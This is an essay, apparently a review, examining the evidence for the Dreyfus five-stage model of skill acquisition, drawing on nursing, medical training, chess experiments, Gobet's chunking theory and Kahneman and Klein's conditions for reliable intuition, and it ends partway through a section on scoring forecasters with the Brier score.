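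The link between stages and time has since become a convention. *Novice to Expert Nursing Theorist*, a chapter for nursing students, places novices in the first year of education, calls new graduates advanced beginners, and puts the competent stage at one to two years in practice. Defining the stages by time makes it impossible to test whether nurses reach higher stages with time. Time is also a poor guide to stage. In a study published in the 1996 book by Benner's team, Jane Rubin examined nurses who had more than five years' experience but had not become experts, and concluded that they did not recognise distinctions between patients' conditions that expert nurses rely on.

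In *From Novice to Mastery-II*, Benner (2022) wrote that her account of how nurses change rests on "extensive research". The research is extensive, and it contains many vivid descriptions of good nursing. Dall'Alba and Sandberg, who criticise the model, praise these descriptions but argue that Benner achieved them despite the stages.

A Swedish survey avoided the problem of sorting people in advance. Rosander, Forslund Frykedal and colleagues (2021), in *Experiences from leading parental education groups*, asked 437 midwives and child healthcare nurses what they found hardest and most rewarding about leading groups of new parents. They estimated each person's experience by multiplying the years spent leading groups by the number of groups per year and meetings per group. The average was 172 sessions, and the most experienced leader had run 960.

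Less experienced leaders more often mentioned themselves, such as their own professional shortcomings, while more experienced leaders more often mentioned the group, such as how to handle strong emotions or make people feel safe. The researchers then ranked the difficulties and rewards and found that higher ranks went with more experience, with correlations of 0.29 and 0.27 (1 would be a perfect match). Experience accounted for less than a tenth of the differences in rank.

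Even these figures are probably too high. The researchers ranked each difficulty by the typical experience of the people who mentioned it, then used the same people to test whether rank correlates with experience. This procedure tends to produce a positive correlation even when the answers are random. The researchers didn't assign anyone to a stage, and they used the Dreyfus model only to interpret their results. Their survey suggests that leaders' concerns change somewhat with practice, but a rank correlation can't show whether the change is gradual or happens in stages.

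### Doctors and surgeons

The US body that accredits the training of resident doctors uses "milestones", which describe what a resident should be able to do at successive levels. Carraccio and colleagues had proposed using the Dreyfus stages to chart residents' progress. ICE Blog's *Education Theory Made Practical*, a guide for medical teachers, notes that educators often encourage assessors to treat the numbered levels as points on a continuum. That is sensible, but doing so means dropping the claim that a resident's thinking changes in kind from one level to the next.

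*Skill progression models in emergency medicine training* (Katyal and Krishnan, 2025) reviews 52 publications on how emergency doctors learn procedures, which cite the Dreyfus model more often than any other theory. Seventeen of the 52 were empirical studies of emergency medicine or similar work, and the rest were theory, reviews and guidelines, which can make a model popular without testing it.

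The review also shows that instructors interpret the milestones differently and assess residents inconsistently. They vary in when they trust a resident to work with less supervision, especially on rare and dangerous procedures. Some programmes still promote residents by year of training instead of by what they can do. A resident's level may therefore partly reflect who did the rating or how long the resident has been there. Even if instructors agreed, an employer would need to compare the ratings with how the residents' patients fare later.

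*Dreyfus scale-based feedback increased medical students' satisfaction with the complex cluster part* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in Taiwan of whether feedback based on the stages helps medical students. Their teachers compared two sets of 162 final-year students learning to interview and examine patients. Instructors rated the classes of 2015–2016 from "poor" to "excellent". They rated the classes of 2017–2018 from "novice" to "expert" during the harder part of the course. Both sets scored about 85 on a practical exam before the harder part. On the exam after it, the earlier students averaged 72.5 and the later ones 86.4.

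A gap of 14 points is large, but several things other than the stages could explain it:

- The researchers did not assign students to the two kinds of feedback at random. They compared different years, so anything else that changed between those years could have affected the scores.
- The new form had ten specific items, such as time management during an examination, while the old one had six. More detailed feedback might have helped whatever the levels were called.
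- Students took the exam in groups of nine and received a group score, so each set contained 18 groups and not 162 independent results.
- Instructors marked the earlier students' final exam with the old form, and may have marked the later students with the new one.

Huang and colleagues assumed the stages were real and asked whether a form based on them is useful. The form could work just as well even if the stages are only convenient labels for gradual improvement.

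*Neuromonitoring Correlates of Expertise Level in Surgical Performers* (Hannah, Turner and colleagues, 2022) reviews 19 studies that recorded brain activity while people performed, watched or imagined surgical tasks. The studies had between seven and 62 participants, and most compared medical students or other beginners with surgeons. On most tasks, beginners showed more activity than experts in the prefrontal cortex, which people use for planning and conscious control. This fits the idea that beginners have to work things out. Under time pressure, though, activity rose in more experienced trainees and fell in less experienced ones, so low activity alone does not show expertise.

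In one study in the review, beginners stitching through keyhole instruments performed as well as experts after two weeks of training, but their prefrontal activity was still four to five times as high. At least on a simple task, then, people can produce equally good work while their brains work quite differently. Brain scans could therefore suggest that someone is still at an early stage even when their work is as good as an expert's, and the work alone would not reveal that difference.

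Another of the 19 studies used a questionnaire based on the Dreyfus model to sort its ten participants into two beginners, five people classed together as competent or proficient, and three experts. Experts needed the least mental effort, and beginners needed the most on the tasks they attempted. On the hardest task, a simulated operation to join the bladder to the urethra, the experts took about half as long as the middle group. But the researchers had merged two of the stages, so they could not look for a boundary between them, and ten people are too few to tell gradual change from sudden change.

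Hannah and colleagues cautioned that these results may reflect what inexperience looks like in the brain more than expertise. Many tasks were so easy that residents did as well as senior surgeons, and in one study some of the supposed experts had done as few as eight keyhole operations. The researchers recommended following the same surgeons through their training or even their careers.

### Objections and replies

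Gobet and Chassy argue that it is unclear whether a stage describes a person or a piece of behaviour. If it describes a person, the model is wrong, because people who are fluent in one part of a field can be much less fluent in another. If it describes a piece of behaviour, the model explains much less, and it makes little sense to ask how many years a nurse needs to reach a stage. Benner herself often wrote that nurses perform at different levels in different situations.

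Rousse and Dreyfus accept that an expert can move among all five stages in a single performance, so in effect they treat the stages as describing behaviour rather than people. This position is coherent and keeps the part of the model that matters most to teachers, who can still ask what kind of help someone needs with a particular task. But it doesn't fit how hospitals and training programmes use the model when they assign a stage to a person.

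Another objection is to the brothers' central claim that skill moves from the abstract to the concrete. Gobet and Chassy point to physics, where beginners sort problems by surface details and experts use deep, abstract principles. Norman (2005) reached a similar view in a review of research on medical expertise. He argued that this expertise lies in having several kinds of knowledge available, and that practice with many examples builds both an understanding of concepts and a store of solved problems.

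A defender could reply that expert physicists seem to see the relevant principle at once, which is what the model means by intuition. I think this reply keeps the claim that experts see what a situation calls for, but gives up the claim that they stop relying on abstraction. Peña's 2010 verdict on clinical skills was also mixed. He allowed that the model may partly explain how people acquire some skills, but doubted that it explains how doctors learn to solve clinical problems, because doctors draw on both explicit and implicit knowledge.

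Dall'Alba and Sandberg's main complaint is that stages hide what a person is learning. Their evidence comes from interviews with 13 medical students, and observations of them with patients, during a five-and-a-half-year degree. Two students, whom they call Max and Ingrid, were novices by the model's definition when they began clinical work. Max thought a doctor's job was to match a patient's problem to the solutions the health system offers, and to tell the patient if there were none. Ingrid thought it was to look after each patient in the way that suited them. By the end of the degree both were more confident and fluent, but Max was still matching problems to solutions, and he considered many of his patients' social difficulties outside a doctor's role.

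Gloria Dall'Alba and Jörgen Sandberg propose replacing the stages with two dimensions, one for growing skill and one for how a person understands the work. Someone can move a long way along the first without moving on the second. This seems right, and it matters when hiring analysts, because two equally experienced analysts might differ over whether their job is to produce a number or to help a client think. But it does not refute the stages. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who developed the five-stage model, could accept that the two analysts differ and still say that each will pass from rules to intuition in their own way of practising.

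Observations of students are easy to fit to either the five-stage model or Dall'Alba and Sandberg's model. *Monitoring progression of clinical reasoning skills during health sciences education*, which observed students discussing clinical cases, likens first-year students' reliance on theory to the rule-following of the novice stage, and describes students' later development as in line with Dall'Alba and Sandberg's two dimensions.

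Another objection is that novices may follow rules only because their instructors give them rules. Dall'Alba and Sandberg point out that giving rules to beginners is a teaching method, and not necessarily the best one. They would rather have beginners take part in the work of skilled teams. Gobet and Chassy add that people often learn skills without any verbal instruction. The brothers' 1980 report covered only learners with an instructor or a manual, so these cases do not contradict it. But if the first stage describes a common way of teaching, other ways might produce a different first stage.

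Some of Benner's defenders reject the demand for measurement. *Intuition and expertise* (Paley, 1996) examined a dispute in which English criticised her work from the standpoint of cognitive psychology and Darbyshire defended it against what he called a "positivist" attack. Benner argued that purely quantitative experiments cannot capture what it means to care for a patient. Gobet and Chassy replied that researchers have measured empathy in psychotherapy. They also pointed out that Hubert Dreyfus himself cited recordings of Air Force instructors' eye movements in simulated flight to show that experts do not follow rules.

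They also saw a paradox in Benner's method, since she used group interviews to study knowledge that experts supposedly can't put into words. But a nurse can describe what she noticed about a patient without being able to explain how she noticed it, which weakens this objection. Interviews are a good way to learn what nursing is like, but finding out whether nurses change in steps takes repeated measurements over time.

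### What a proper test would need

Dall'Alba and Sandberg searched for every empirical study that had used the model and found none that demonstrated step-by-step progression. Gobet and Chassy explained why such evidence is hard to get. Developmental psychologists have long argued over whether children develop in stages, and they have found that settling the question takes large amounts of numerical data and demanding mathematics. One tool is catastrophe theory, which describes how a gradual cause can produce a sudden jump, as when slowly heated water starts to boil.

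Researchers have come closer to properly testing a different stage theory, which holds that new teachers worry first about themselves, then about their tasks and finally about their effect on pupils. For *Longitudinal Research on Beginning Teacher Development* (2007), 79 new teachers filled in a questionnaire about their concerns six times over two years. Repeated answers from the same people let a researcher check whether concerns change in the predicted order.

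A similar study of analysts could give a group of trainees a comparable forecasting problem every few months for several years. The researchers would record which facts each trainee asked for, how long they took to settle on an approach, and how accurate their forecasts were. If the five stages are real, most trainees should keep to one way of working for a while, then change quickly to the next, and they should all go through the stages in the same order. If skill grows gradually, their results should slowly improve with no common plateaus. Since the researchers would record accuracy separately, they could also see whether forecasts improve when a trainee's way of working changes.

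## Whether experts act without deliberating

In *Mind over Machine*, Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus wrote that, as long as nothing unusual is happening, a person at the fifth stage neither solves problems nor makes decisions but does "what normally works". Critics have argued ever since about how much of experts' work counts as normal.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote in *From Socrates to Expert Systems* that even the best experts think before they act when they have time. Some readers mistakenly take the brothers' claim to mean that experts never reflect, and the brothers are partly to blame. In the same essay they wrote that an expert normally "does not even think", and in 2007 Hubert wrote that "the enemy of expertise is thought".

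The brothers made three separate claims about thinking, and evidence against one can leave the others standing:

- Experts in familiar situations act without working out what to do.
- Experts who do stop to think examine their intuitions instead of calculating.
- Thinking adds little to the quality of what an expert does.

Most of the evidence comes from chess, because ratings measure how well people play and a clock controls how long they can think.

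### A chess master doing sums

The brothers ran one test of their own, in which Stuart asked Julio Kaplan, an international master, to play at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. Kaplan more than held his own over a series of games. The brothers concluded that a strong player can produce fluent, coordinated chess while his analytical mind is busy with something else. They compared him to a politician who can recognise faces in a receiving line while doing sums.

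The result comes from one player under one set of conditions. In *Expertise and Intuition* (2009), Gobet and Chassy objected that the brothers did not report how far apart the two players were in strength, how Kaplan played without the sums, or whether the set-up also disturbed his opponent. The lack of a comparison with Kaplan's normal play matters most. Suppose he would normally have won eight games out of ten against this opponent, and won six while adding. He would still have more than held his own, but the sums would have reduced his wins by a quarter.

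Better-controlled experiments suggest that experts do deliberate. In 1995 Robbins and colleagues gave a larger group of chess players a second task that occupied the central executive, the part of working memory that directs attention, and the players chose substantially worse moves. The positions were tactical, requiring precise calculation a few moves ahead, so the brothers could reply that intuition is enough for long-range planning. Gobet and Chassy answered that tactics are crucial at some point in nearly every game between masters.

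Speed chess gives the Dreyfus brothers more support. Bruce Burns found in 2004 that results in speed chess, at about five seconds a move, share 81 per cent of their variance with ratings from standard chess, at about three minutes a move (a correlation of 0.9). People who play well slowly therefore nearly always play well fast. But the correlation doesn't measure how much deliberation helps, because it would be perfect if three minutes of thought improved everyone's play by the same amount, however large.

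To find out what thinking adds, researchers have to compare the same player with more and less time. Gobet and Herbert Simon made this comparison in 1996 for Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, using events in which he faced several strong opponents at once and had to move quickly. He performed at a rating of about 2,646, compared with his usual 2,750. Gobet and Simon considered the drop slight. Other psychologists considered it large, because it would have moved him from first to around 60th in the world.

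Under the rating formula, a player who is stronger by *d* points should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game on average, counting a draw as half. For a gap of 104 points this is about 0.65, so an unhurried Kasparov would beat a hurried one by about 65 points to 35 over 100 games. Both sides can cite this result, because he kept most of his strength without long thought but lost enough to separate the world's best player from a very good grandmaster.

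Quick judgement improves with skill. In *Intuition in chess*, 63 players, from candidate masters to world-class players, evaluated positions they saw only briefly. The better players judged more accurately, and skill explained 44 per cent of the variance in errors. Outside chess, the psychologist Gary Klein found that fire commanders under time pressure often do the right thing without considering alternatives. In *Philosophical and Psychological Accounts of Expertise and Experts*, Stichter counts this kind of decision, in which recognising the situation brings a response to mind, and automaticity as the two main features of expert performance.

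The evidence therefore supports the claim that experts can act well without deliberating. It does not support the claim that deliberating adds little.

### Patterns and search

Fernand Gobet has developed the most detailed rival account. His *Three Views on Expertise* (2017) starts from limits that experts share with everyone else. People can attend to only one thing at a time, hold about four items in visual short-term memory and examine perhaps ten chess positions a minute. At three minutes a move, a player can look at about 30 positions. A typical middlegame position allows roughly 30 moves, with roughly 30 replies to each, so there are about 900 positions after one move by each side. Examining them all would take an hour and a half.

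In Gobet's account, experts get round these limits by learning patterns. With practice they form chunks, groups of elements that they see as a single unit, such as a common arrangement of pawns around a king. Forming a new chunk takes about eight seconds. Some chunks grow into templates, which have a fixed core and slots for details that vary. Practice also links patterns to actions, such as putting a rook on an open line. When a player recognises the pattern, the action comes to mind immediately, and this is most of what Gobet means by intuition. The player then looks ahead, but only along the few lines of play that the patterns suggest.

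Gobet agrees with the Dreyfus brothers that intuition is fast, depends on perception and takes years to build. But the brothers thought that an expert chess player stores a position as "an unanalyzable whole", while Gobet thinks that players store parts of positions and combine them.

Memory experiments can help decide between these views. If experts only remember whole situations, they should have no advantage when chess pieces are scattered at random, because nobody has played from such a position. Gobet and Simon used a computer model of chunking to predict that experts would still do better, because a random arrangement will contain a few familiar groups by chance and experts know more of these groups. *The Future of Expertise* (Gobet, 2018) reports that a reanalysis of chess experiments and a later review covering other fields both supported the prediction. This is good evidence that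 experts store parts of positions, although remembering a position is a different task from choosing a move.

The Dreyfus brothers objected to pattern theories because a chess position contains several chunks, each of which may suggest a different move, and Simon's early theory did not explain how a player chooses among them. In Gobet's version, players choose partly by looking ahead. This makes deliberation a normal part of how experts choose, whereas the brothers treated it as an interruption.

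### The 2018 exchange

Gobet's article in the *Journal of Expertise* started a direct argument with Stuart Dreyfus. Gobet used the five-stage model as an example of the mistakes people make when researchers in different fields don't talk to each other. He wrote that the Dreyfus brothers deny that experts search or think analytically, and that they ignore a large body of evidence that began with Adriaan de Groot's studies of chess players. He left it to future historians to explain how a theory he considered at odds with the data and common sense had become so influential.

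Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, called this a straw man. They cited a section of *Mind over Machine* in which a chess master examines sequences of moves and then judges the resulting positions intuitively, putting "calculation in the service of intuition". They also pointed out that Stuart Dreyfus had discussed de Groot's work in his paper on business models. He had argued there that looking ahead works in chess because a future position is as complete as the current one, so a player can judge it just as intuitively. He warned against assuming that skilled people in other fields do the same, and added that strong masters play well even at ten seconds a move.

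Gobet replied by treating normal and abnormal situations separately. He wrote that the Dreyfus brothers clearly do rule out search in normal situations, and that de Groot's records refute them. De Groot's *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978) describes sessions from 1938 to 1943 in which players saw an unfamiliar position from a real game and chose a move as if in a tournament, thinking aloud as they did so. In *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, Gobet (2018) noted that every record from the standard experiment contains search. One of the three positions he discussed was ordinary, and several players compared it to positions or openings they knew.

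De Groot's players may have searched more than they would have in their own games, because he gave them positions from other people's games and asked them to report their plans and calculations. But tournament players often think for several minutes over their own games too, and the brothers need to explain what the players are doing in that time.

Gobet accused the Dreyfus brothers of contradicting themselves about how experts handle abnormal situations. They wrote that an expert's deliberation "does not require calculative problem solving", and a few pages later described a master calculating. Gobet was right that their book never specifies when each description applies, but wrong to write that they deny all search, since their chess master searches.

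### Two kinds of deliberation

Rousse and Dreyfus supplied the missing conditions in their 2021 chapter by distinguishing two ways in which experts deliberate. One is calculative deliberation, which an expert falls back on when no perspective comes to mind or the one that does turns out not to fit. This happens even to very experienced people, for instance when a sport changes its rules or a software company changes its program. The expert then applies rules and maxims as a less skilled performer would, and usually performs worse for a while.

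Perspectival deliberation starts from a situation that the expert already understands intuitively. The expert tests that understanding and may replace it with a better one. Rousse and Dreyfus give two examples of how this works:

- Two or more perspectives occur to the expert, who has to choose between them. The expert imagines what would follow from each, judges the results, and weighs up confidence, risk and urgency. If there is time, the expert may ask someone more experienced.
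- One perspective occurs to the expert, but something feels wrong. The expert concentrates on details that seem unimportant from this perspective, in case they turn out to be central to another. A chess player who does this may discover what the opponent is planning.

Their most dramatic example is the 1949 Mann Gulch fire in Montana. Wagner Dodge led a crew of smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote areas. When the fire suddenly came towards them from 200 yards away, Dodge ordered the crew to head for the top of the ridge. As the fire gained on them, he stopped in tall grass, lit a fire and told the others to lie down in the burned patch. They thought he had gone mad and kept running. Dodge survived in the ashes. Two of the others survived and thirteen died.

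Rousse and Dreyfus suggest that Dodge first saw the grass as something to push through, sensed that it might matter, and then saw it as fuel he could burn to make a refuge. This is plausible, but they inferred his thoughts from other writers' accounts of the fire. Dodge might equally have reasoned step by step that fire can't cross ground that has already burned, which would make the episode an example of fast calculation under pressure.

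The distinction answers Gobet's charge of contradiction, because it specifies when each kind of deliberation occurs. It is also a concession, because an expert who imagines the positions that would follow from two possible moves is doing look-ahead search, which Gobet says chess experts do. *Mind over Machine* warned that conscious calculation takes an expert back to the level of a competent performer at best. In the 2021 chapter, looking ahead can be part of expert performance as long as the expert finds the options and judges the outcomes by intuition. This is close to Gobet's view that patterns guide a selective search. The main remaining disagreement is whether experts store whole situations or parts of them.

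Rousse and Dreyfus also expect perspectival deliberation from some experts "when stakes are high and time allows". Almost every important move in tournament chess fits that description. So does most work by analysts, who have days or weeks to answer questions that matter to their clients. The model now allows for frequent deliberation in both settings, and its claim that experts act without deliberating applies mainly to fast or routine work.

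Deliberation can be decisive even if it is rare. In an invented example, a chess player makes 40 moves in a game. Thirty-six are familiar, and she plays each soundly 99 per cent of the time without thinking. The other four are difficult, and she finds a sound move in each 60 per cent of the time if she plays at once and 90 per cent if she thinks.

| | 36 familiar moves all sound | 4 difficult moves all sound | Whole game sound |
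|---|---|---|---|
| Plays every move at once | 0.99^36 = 0.70 | 0.6^4 = 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Thinks about the difficult moves | 0.99^36 = 0.70 | 0.9^4 = 0.66 | 0.46 |

A chess expert who plays 36 of her 40 moves without deliberating fits the Dreyfus brothers' description, but thinking about the other four can make a sound game five times as likely. In 2011, the philosopher Barbara Montero and the chess master Cory Evans made a similar point, writing that a grandmaster can usually beat weaker players by following known rules of thumb, but that games between grandmasters are decided when someone breaks one.

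Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain argue that conscious thought and automatic processes work together in skilled action rather than taking turns. They call this "meshed control". A driver on a familiar road, for example, may steer automatically while she considers which exit will avoid the traffic. Rousse and Dreyfus accept that experts need to control strategy as well as movement, but they think experience can make both automatic. They cite the outfielder who sees that he can't catch the ball and changes his goal without pausing. That example shows that people can change a simple goal without deliberating, but not that they usually handle strategy that way, least of all in slower work. Someone who advises a company on where to build a factory has no reason to leave the strategy to reflex.

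### Practice and knowledge

K. Anders Ericsson, a psychologist who studied elite performers, argued that experts improve through deliberate practice, which is effortful training aimed at specific weaknesses, with feedback from a teacher or coach. He thought that people who settle for smooth, automatic performance stop improving. Rousse and Scapini (2026) reply in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, the latest defence of the model, that the model allows for this because experts who want to keep learning return to effortful work.

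The reply is fair about performance. A violinist can spend the morning correcting her bowing and play the evening concert without thinking about it. But the brothers also made a claim about learning that is harder to reconcile with Ericsson. They wrote that proficiency seems to develop "if, and only if" people absorb experience in an involved way, without theorising about it, and both discouraged learners from analysing their mistakes. In deliberate practice, a learner and a coach analyse mistakes all the time. If people regularly reach a high level this way, the "only if" is wrong, whatever experts do when they perform.

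Montero and Evans went further than Ericsson, arguing that chess experts know their rules of thumb explicitly, apply them consciously and can always justify their moves. Some of these rules are very specific, such as where to put a rook in one type of attack from one opening. They argued that even a player who sees a winning sacrifice instantly can explain that it works in that kind of position. Gobet thinks that they and the Dreyfus brothers overstate their cases. He holds that experts use both rules they can state and patterns they can't.

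Jason Stanley, a philosopher, and John Krakauer, a neurologist, argue in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013) that skilled actions are intentional, so they depend on knowing facts such as what to do to begin. This argument does not depend on experts thinking consciously. Stanley and Krakauer borrow from Aristotle the point that a skilled person can make mistakes on purpose. A clown who trips at the right moment shows skill, unlike a clumsy man who trips in the same way.

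The main challenge to Stanley and Krakauer's view that skill requires knowledge of facts is H.M., a patient who could not retain new facts after brain surgery but still improved at movement tasks with practice. Many neuroscientists take his case as proof that skill doesn't need such knowledge. Stanley and Krakauer reply that practice can make movements more precise without knowledge of facts, but that a skill such as tennis also requires choosing the right action, which depends on knowledge. They add that people can know something without being able to put it into words, so an expert could act instantly, be unable to explain the action, and still be using knowledge. If they are right, how fast experts act can't show whether they rely on facts.

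The philosopher John McDowell argued with Hubert Dreyfus over a similar question. *Hubert Dreyfus on practical intelligence* quotes McDowell's claim that conceptual capacities are "already at work in experiences themselves". He meant capacities that a person can also use in explicit thinking. An analyst who sees at a glance that a sales forecast is too high hasn't reasoned her way there, but she couldn't have seen it without the concepts of forecast and sales. According to *Troubles with anti-intellectualism*, Hubert shared with the people he criticised the assumption that concepts can only guide action through explicit judgement. Without this assumption, an expert can respond immediately and still be responding to reasons.

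McDowell's argument is especially strong for analysts, because their intuition comes from material that is already in words and numbers. A tennis player may not need the concept of topspin to hit a ball with it, but nobody can recognise an inflated forecast, a biased sample or a misleading intelligence report without concepts.

### When an analyst has to give reasons

Clients usually want to know why an analyst believes something, and the Dreyfus brothers thought that asking could do harm. They argued that an expert who has to state rules will recall the ones taught at school, which the expert no longer uses, and so will answer like a beginner. Their example is a ballistics witness who has seen thousands of bullets and has no doubt about which gun fired the bullet in question. If he said only that, the jury would disregard him, so he has to talk about individual marks and link them to the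 gun by general principles, although the brothers thought his expertise lay elsewhere. They complained that courts favour people who testify convincingly over honest experts.

Asking the witness for reasons has a real drawback, but in the Dreyfus brothers' example the witness is right by design. A jury doesn't know that, and another witness might be equally certain about a different gun. If the witness describes the marks, the other side can examine them. The brothers thought a jury should judge him by his past record and good judgement. A record would be an excellent substitute for reasons, but a jury can use it only if somebody has checked his earlier conclusions.

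Someone who has to explain a judgement can still be an expert in the Dreyfus sense, provided the explanation comes afterwards. Stuart's expert marketing manager is still an expert when he writes out a formal comparison to persuade his superior, because he had already seen what to do. But if an organisation makes someone score ten factors and add up the total before forming a view, that person is deliberating calculatively, however experienced they are.

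Rousse and Scapini accept more readily than the Dreyfus brothers did that experts can explain their judgements. They define judgement as reflective thought that includes grasping why something is going well or badly, and they point out that good teachers and coaches can usually put their judgements into words, though an explanation can only approximate the intuition behind it. Their view allows for articulate experts, so it suits analysts better than the ballistics example does.

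Clients should still be careful about treating an analyst's reasons as a record of how the analyst thought. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Gobet showed in 2008 that experts can be wrong about their own thinking. They gave chess experts a position with a familiar solution and a better but unusual one. After the players found the familiar solution, the researchers asked them to look for a better one. The players said they were doing so, and believed it, but recordings of their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the parts of the board that mattered for the solution they already had.

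This study also shows why experts need to test their first perspective. The players found the familiar answer easily, and it then kept them from finding the better one even though they were looking for alternatives. Rousse and Dreyfus recommend perspectival deliberation for this problem, but the players' failure suggests that experts can't always do it alone. Consulting other people and taking their different views seriously, as the Dreyfus brothers advise, is probably more reliable than private reflection.

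An analyst's reasons can be useful even if they don't describe how she reached her judgement. Suppose she tells a retailer that next April's sales forecast is too high because last April included Easter and next April won't. She may have noticed this only after sensing that the number was wrong, but the retailer can still check the calendar. If Easter falls in March, he has good grounds for lowering the forecast. If it falls in April, her reason is wrong, though her sense that the forecast was too high could still be correct.

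In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates held that people who can't explain the principles of an activity haven't mastered it, even if they reliably get results. The Dreyfus brothers came close to the opposite view, that needing reasons is a sign that someone isn't yet an expert. Stanley and Krakauer reject both views, and they seem right to do so for pilots and goalkeepers. But analysts produce advice for other people to act on, so explaining is part of their job, and someone can be much better at seeing the answer than at explaining it.

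Dodge's crew died because he could not make them see in a few seconds what he saw. Analysts usually have more time, so they can write down a first judgement before working out the reasons for it, and then show the client both that judgement and the one they reach after reasoning. If the two differ, the client can ask what changed, and can later compare each with what happened.

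## When experience makes a judge reliable

In 1981, Stuart Dreyfus took it as an axiom that experience, together with talent, produces better managers. Both his case against formal models of management and the five stages depended on this. He accepted that his account of how skill grows would be irrelevant if experienced managers were no more skilled than "novices just out of school" and the most admired were only the luckiest.

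The assumption matters because someone can think as the fifth stage describes and still judge no better than a beginner. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives an example from Daniel Kahneman's own life. In the 1950s, as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he used field tests and an interview to assess candidates for officer training. He felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do in training and in combat. Figures from the officer school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about later candidates. He called this unfounded confidence the illusion of validity.

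A defender of the five-stage model could say that intuition means seeing what a situation calls for, and that Kahneman only felt as if he saw it. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it means that nobody can tell from how a person thinks and feels whether they have reached the fifth stage, and an assessor would have to check the person's results first.

### Regular cues and useful feedback

Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders whose intuition was sound. They expected to disagree when they compared their work, but they mostly agreed. Both accepted Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings to mind stored information that supplies the answer. On this account, skilled intuition requires cues that reliably indicate what happens next, and enough practice and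 feedback for the person to learn them.

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could tell that babies were developing life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which the researchers used to train newcomers.

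Share trading gives fast, clear feedback but fails the first condition. If public information reliably predicted that a share would rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. A trader can therefore watch prices for 30 years without finding a pattern that lasts. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting in the same class, because small accidents can change the course of history.

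Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor often had a feeling that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, and he was often right because he was infecting them by checking their tongues with unwashed hands. An analyst's warning can have the opposite effect. If a minister heeds it and reinforces the border, the attack may never come, and a good warning will look like a false alarm.

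Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a subtler case from sales forecasting. When a shop sells out, its managers know that demand was higher than their stock, but not by how much. Suppose customers want 80 coats one month and 140 the next, and the shop stocks 100 each time. Average demand is 110, but recorded sales are 80 and 100, an average of 90. In experiments, people who learned from records like these underestimated demand, even when they had training in the principles of stock management and a financial incentive to be accurate.

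Cues can be regular without making outcomes certain. A good poker player loses many hands, but experience improves the player's ability to spot favourable bets.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds. Kahneman and Klein argue that correct and faulty intuitions feel the same to the person who has them, and that confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together, regardless of its quality. For example, ten news reports that all copy the same agency story may make an analyst more confident, though they contain no more evidence than the original story.

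### Where analysts' tasks fall

In *Competence in experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau argued that some researchers admired experts and others did not because the two groups had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive researchers had concentrated on fields such as physics, where the problems do not change.

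He found evidence of expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, doctors and auditors were on both lists. Features that favoured good performance included predictable outcomes, plenty of experience, good feedback and a subject that doesn't change while the expert is judging it.

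The Dreyfus brothers took their main examples from fields where experience tends to make judges reliable. Pilots and chess players are on Shanteau's first list, and drivers would fit there too. The people whose work is most like that of Stuart's managers, those who pick staff and shares, are on the second. So the brothers may have been right that experience improved the people they described, but wrong to expect the same in business.

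Intelligence analysts are on the second list, but an occupation is too broad a category for judging an individual. Photo interpreters, who often work for intelligence agencies, are on the first list. Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for professionals to be skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a firm and much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Larrick and Feiler explain that financial analysts can estimate what a company is worth but cannot reliably predict which way its share price will move.

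The two conditions suggest roughly the following for some tasks that analysts do.

| Task | Are there regular cues? | What feedback does the analyst get? | How far to trust an experienced analyst's first impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast next week's sales of a familiar grocery product | Yes | Sales figures within days, unless the product sells out | A long way |
| Estimate what a company is worth | Yes | The market's valuation, at once | A long way |
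| Predict whether its shares will rise this month | Almost none | Clear and quick | Hardly at all |
| Judge whether a government will survive the next six months | Some | Clear, after months | Somewhat, if the analyst has a good record |
| Choose a site for a factory | Some | One result after years, and none for the rejected sites | Only with supporting analysis |
| Forecast a region's politics ten years ahead | Almost none | Too late to learn from | Hardly at all |

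Stuart Dreyfus thought that experience was most valuable for unstructured problems. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments* predicts instead that experts should have the largest advantage on moderately structured problems and the smallest at both extremes. This makes sense because beginners can solve a fully structured problem by following the rules, and a problem with no structure has nothing an experienced person could recognise.

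The researchers tested experts and novices on a complex, moderately unstructured problem. The experts used fewer but more useful pieces of information, made more accurate judgements and agreed with one another more closely. They were also more confident, so confidence and accuracy went together on this task.

### Scoring a forecaster

A single outcome says little about a forecaster. If an analyst gives an event a 70 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, she may still have been right about the odds. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together, usually with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. For forecasts of events that either happen or don't, it is the mean of the squared differences between forecast and outcome:

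Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *f* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Suppose four analysts forecast the same five events, and three of the events happen.

| Analyst's forecasts | Penalty for each of the 3 events that happened | Penalty for each of the 2 that did not | Brier score |
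|---|---|---|---|
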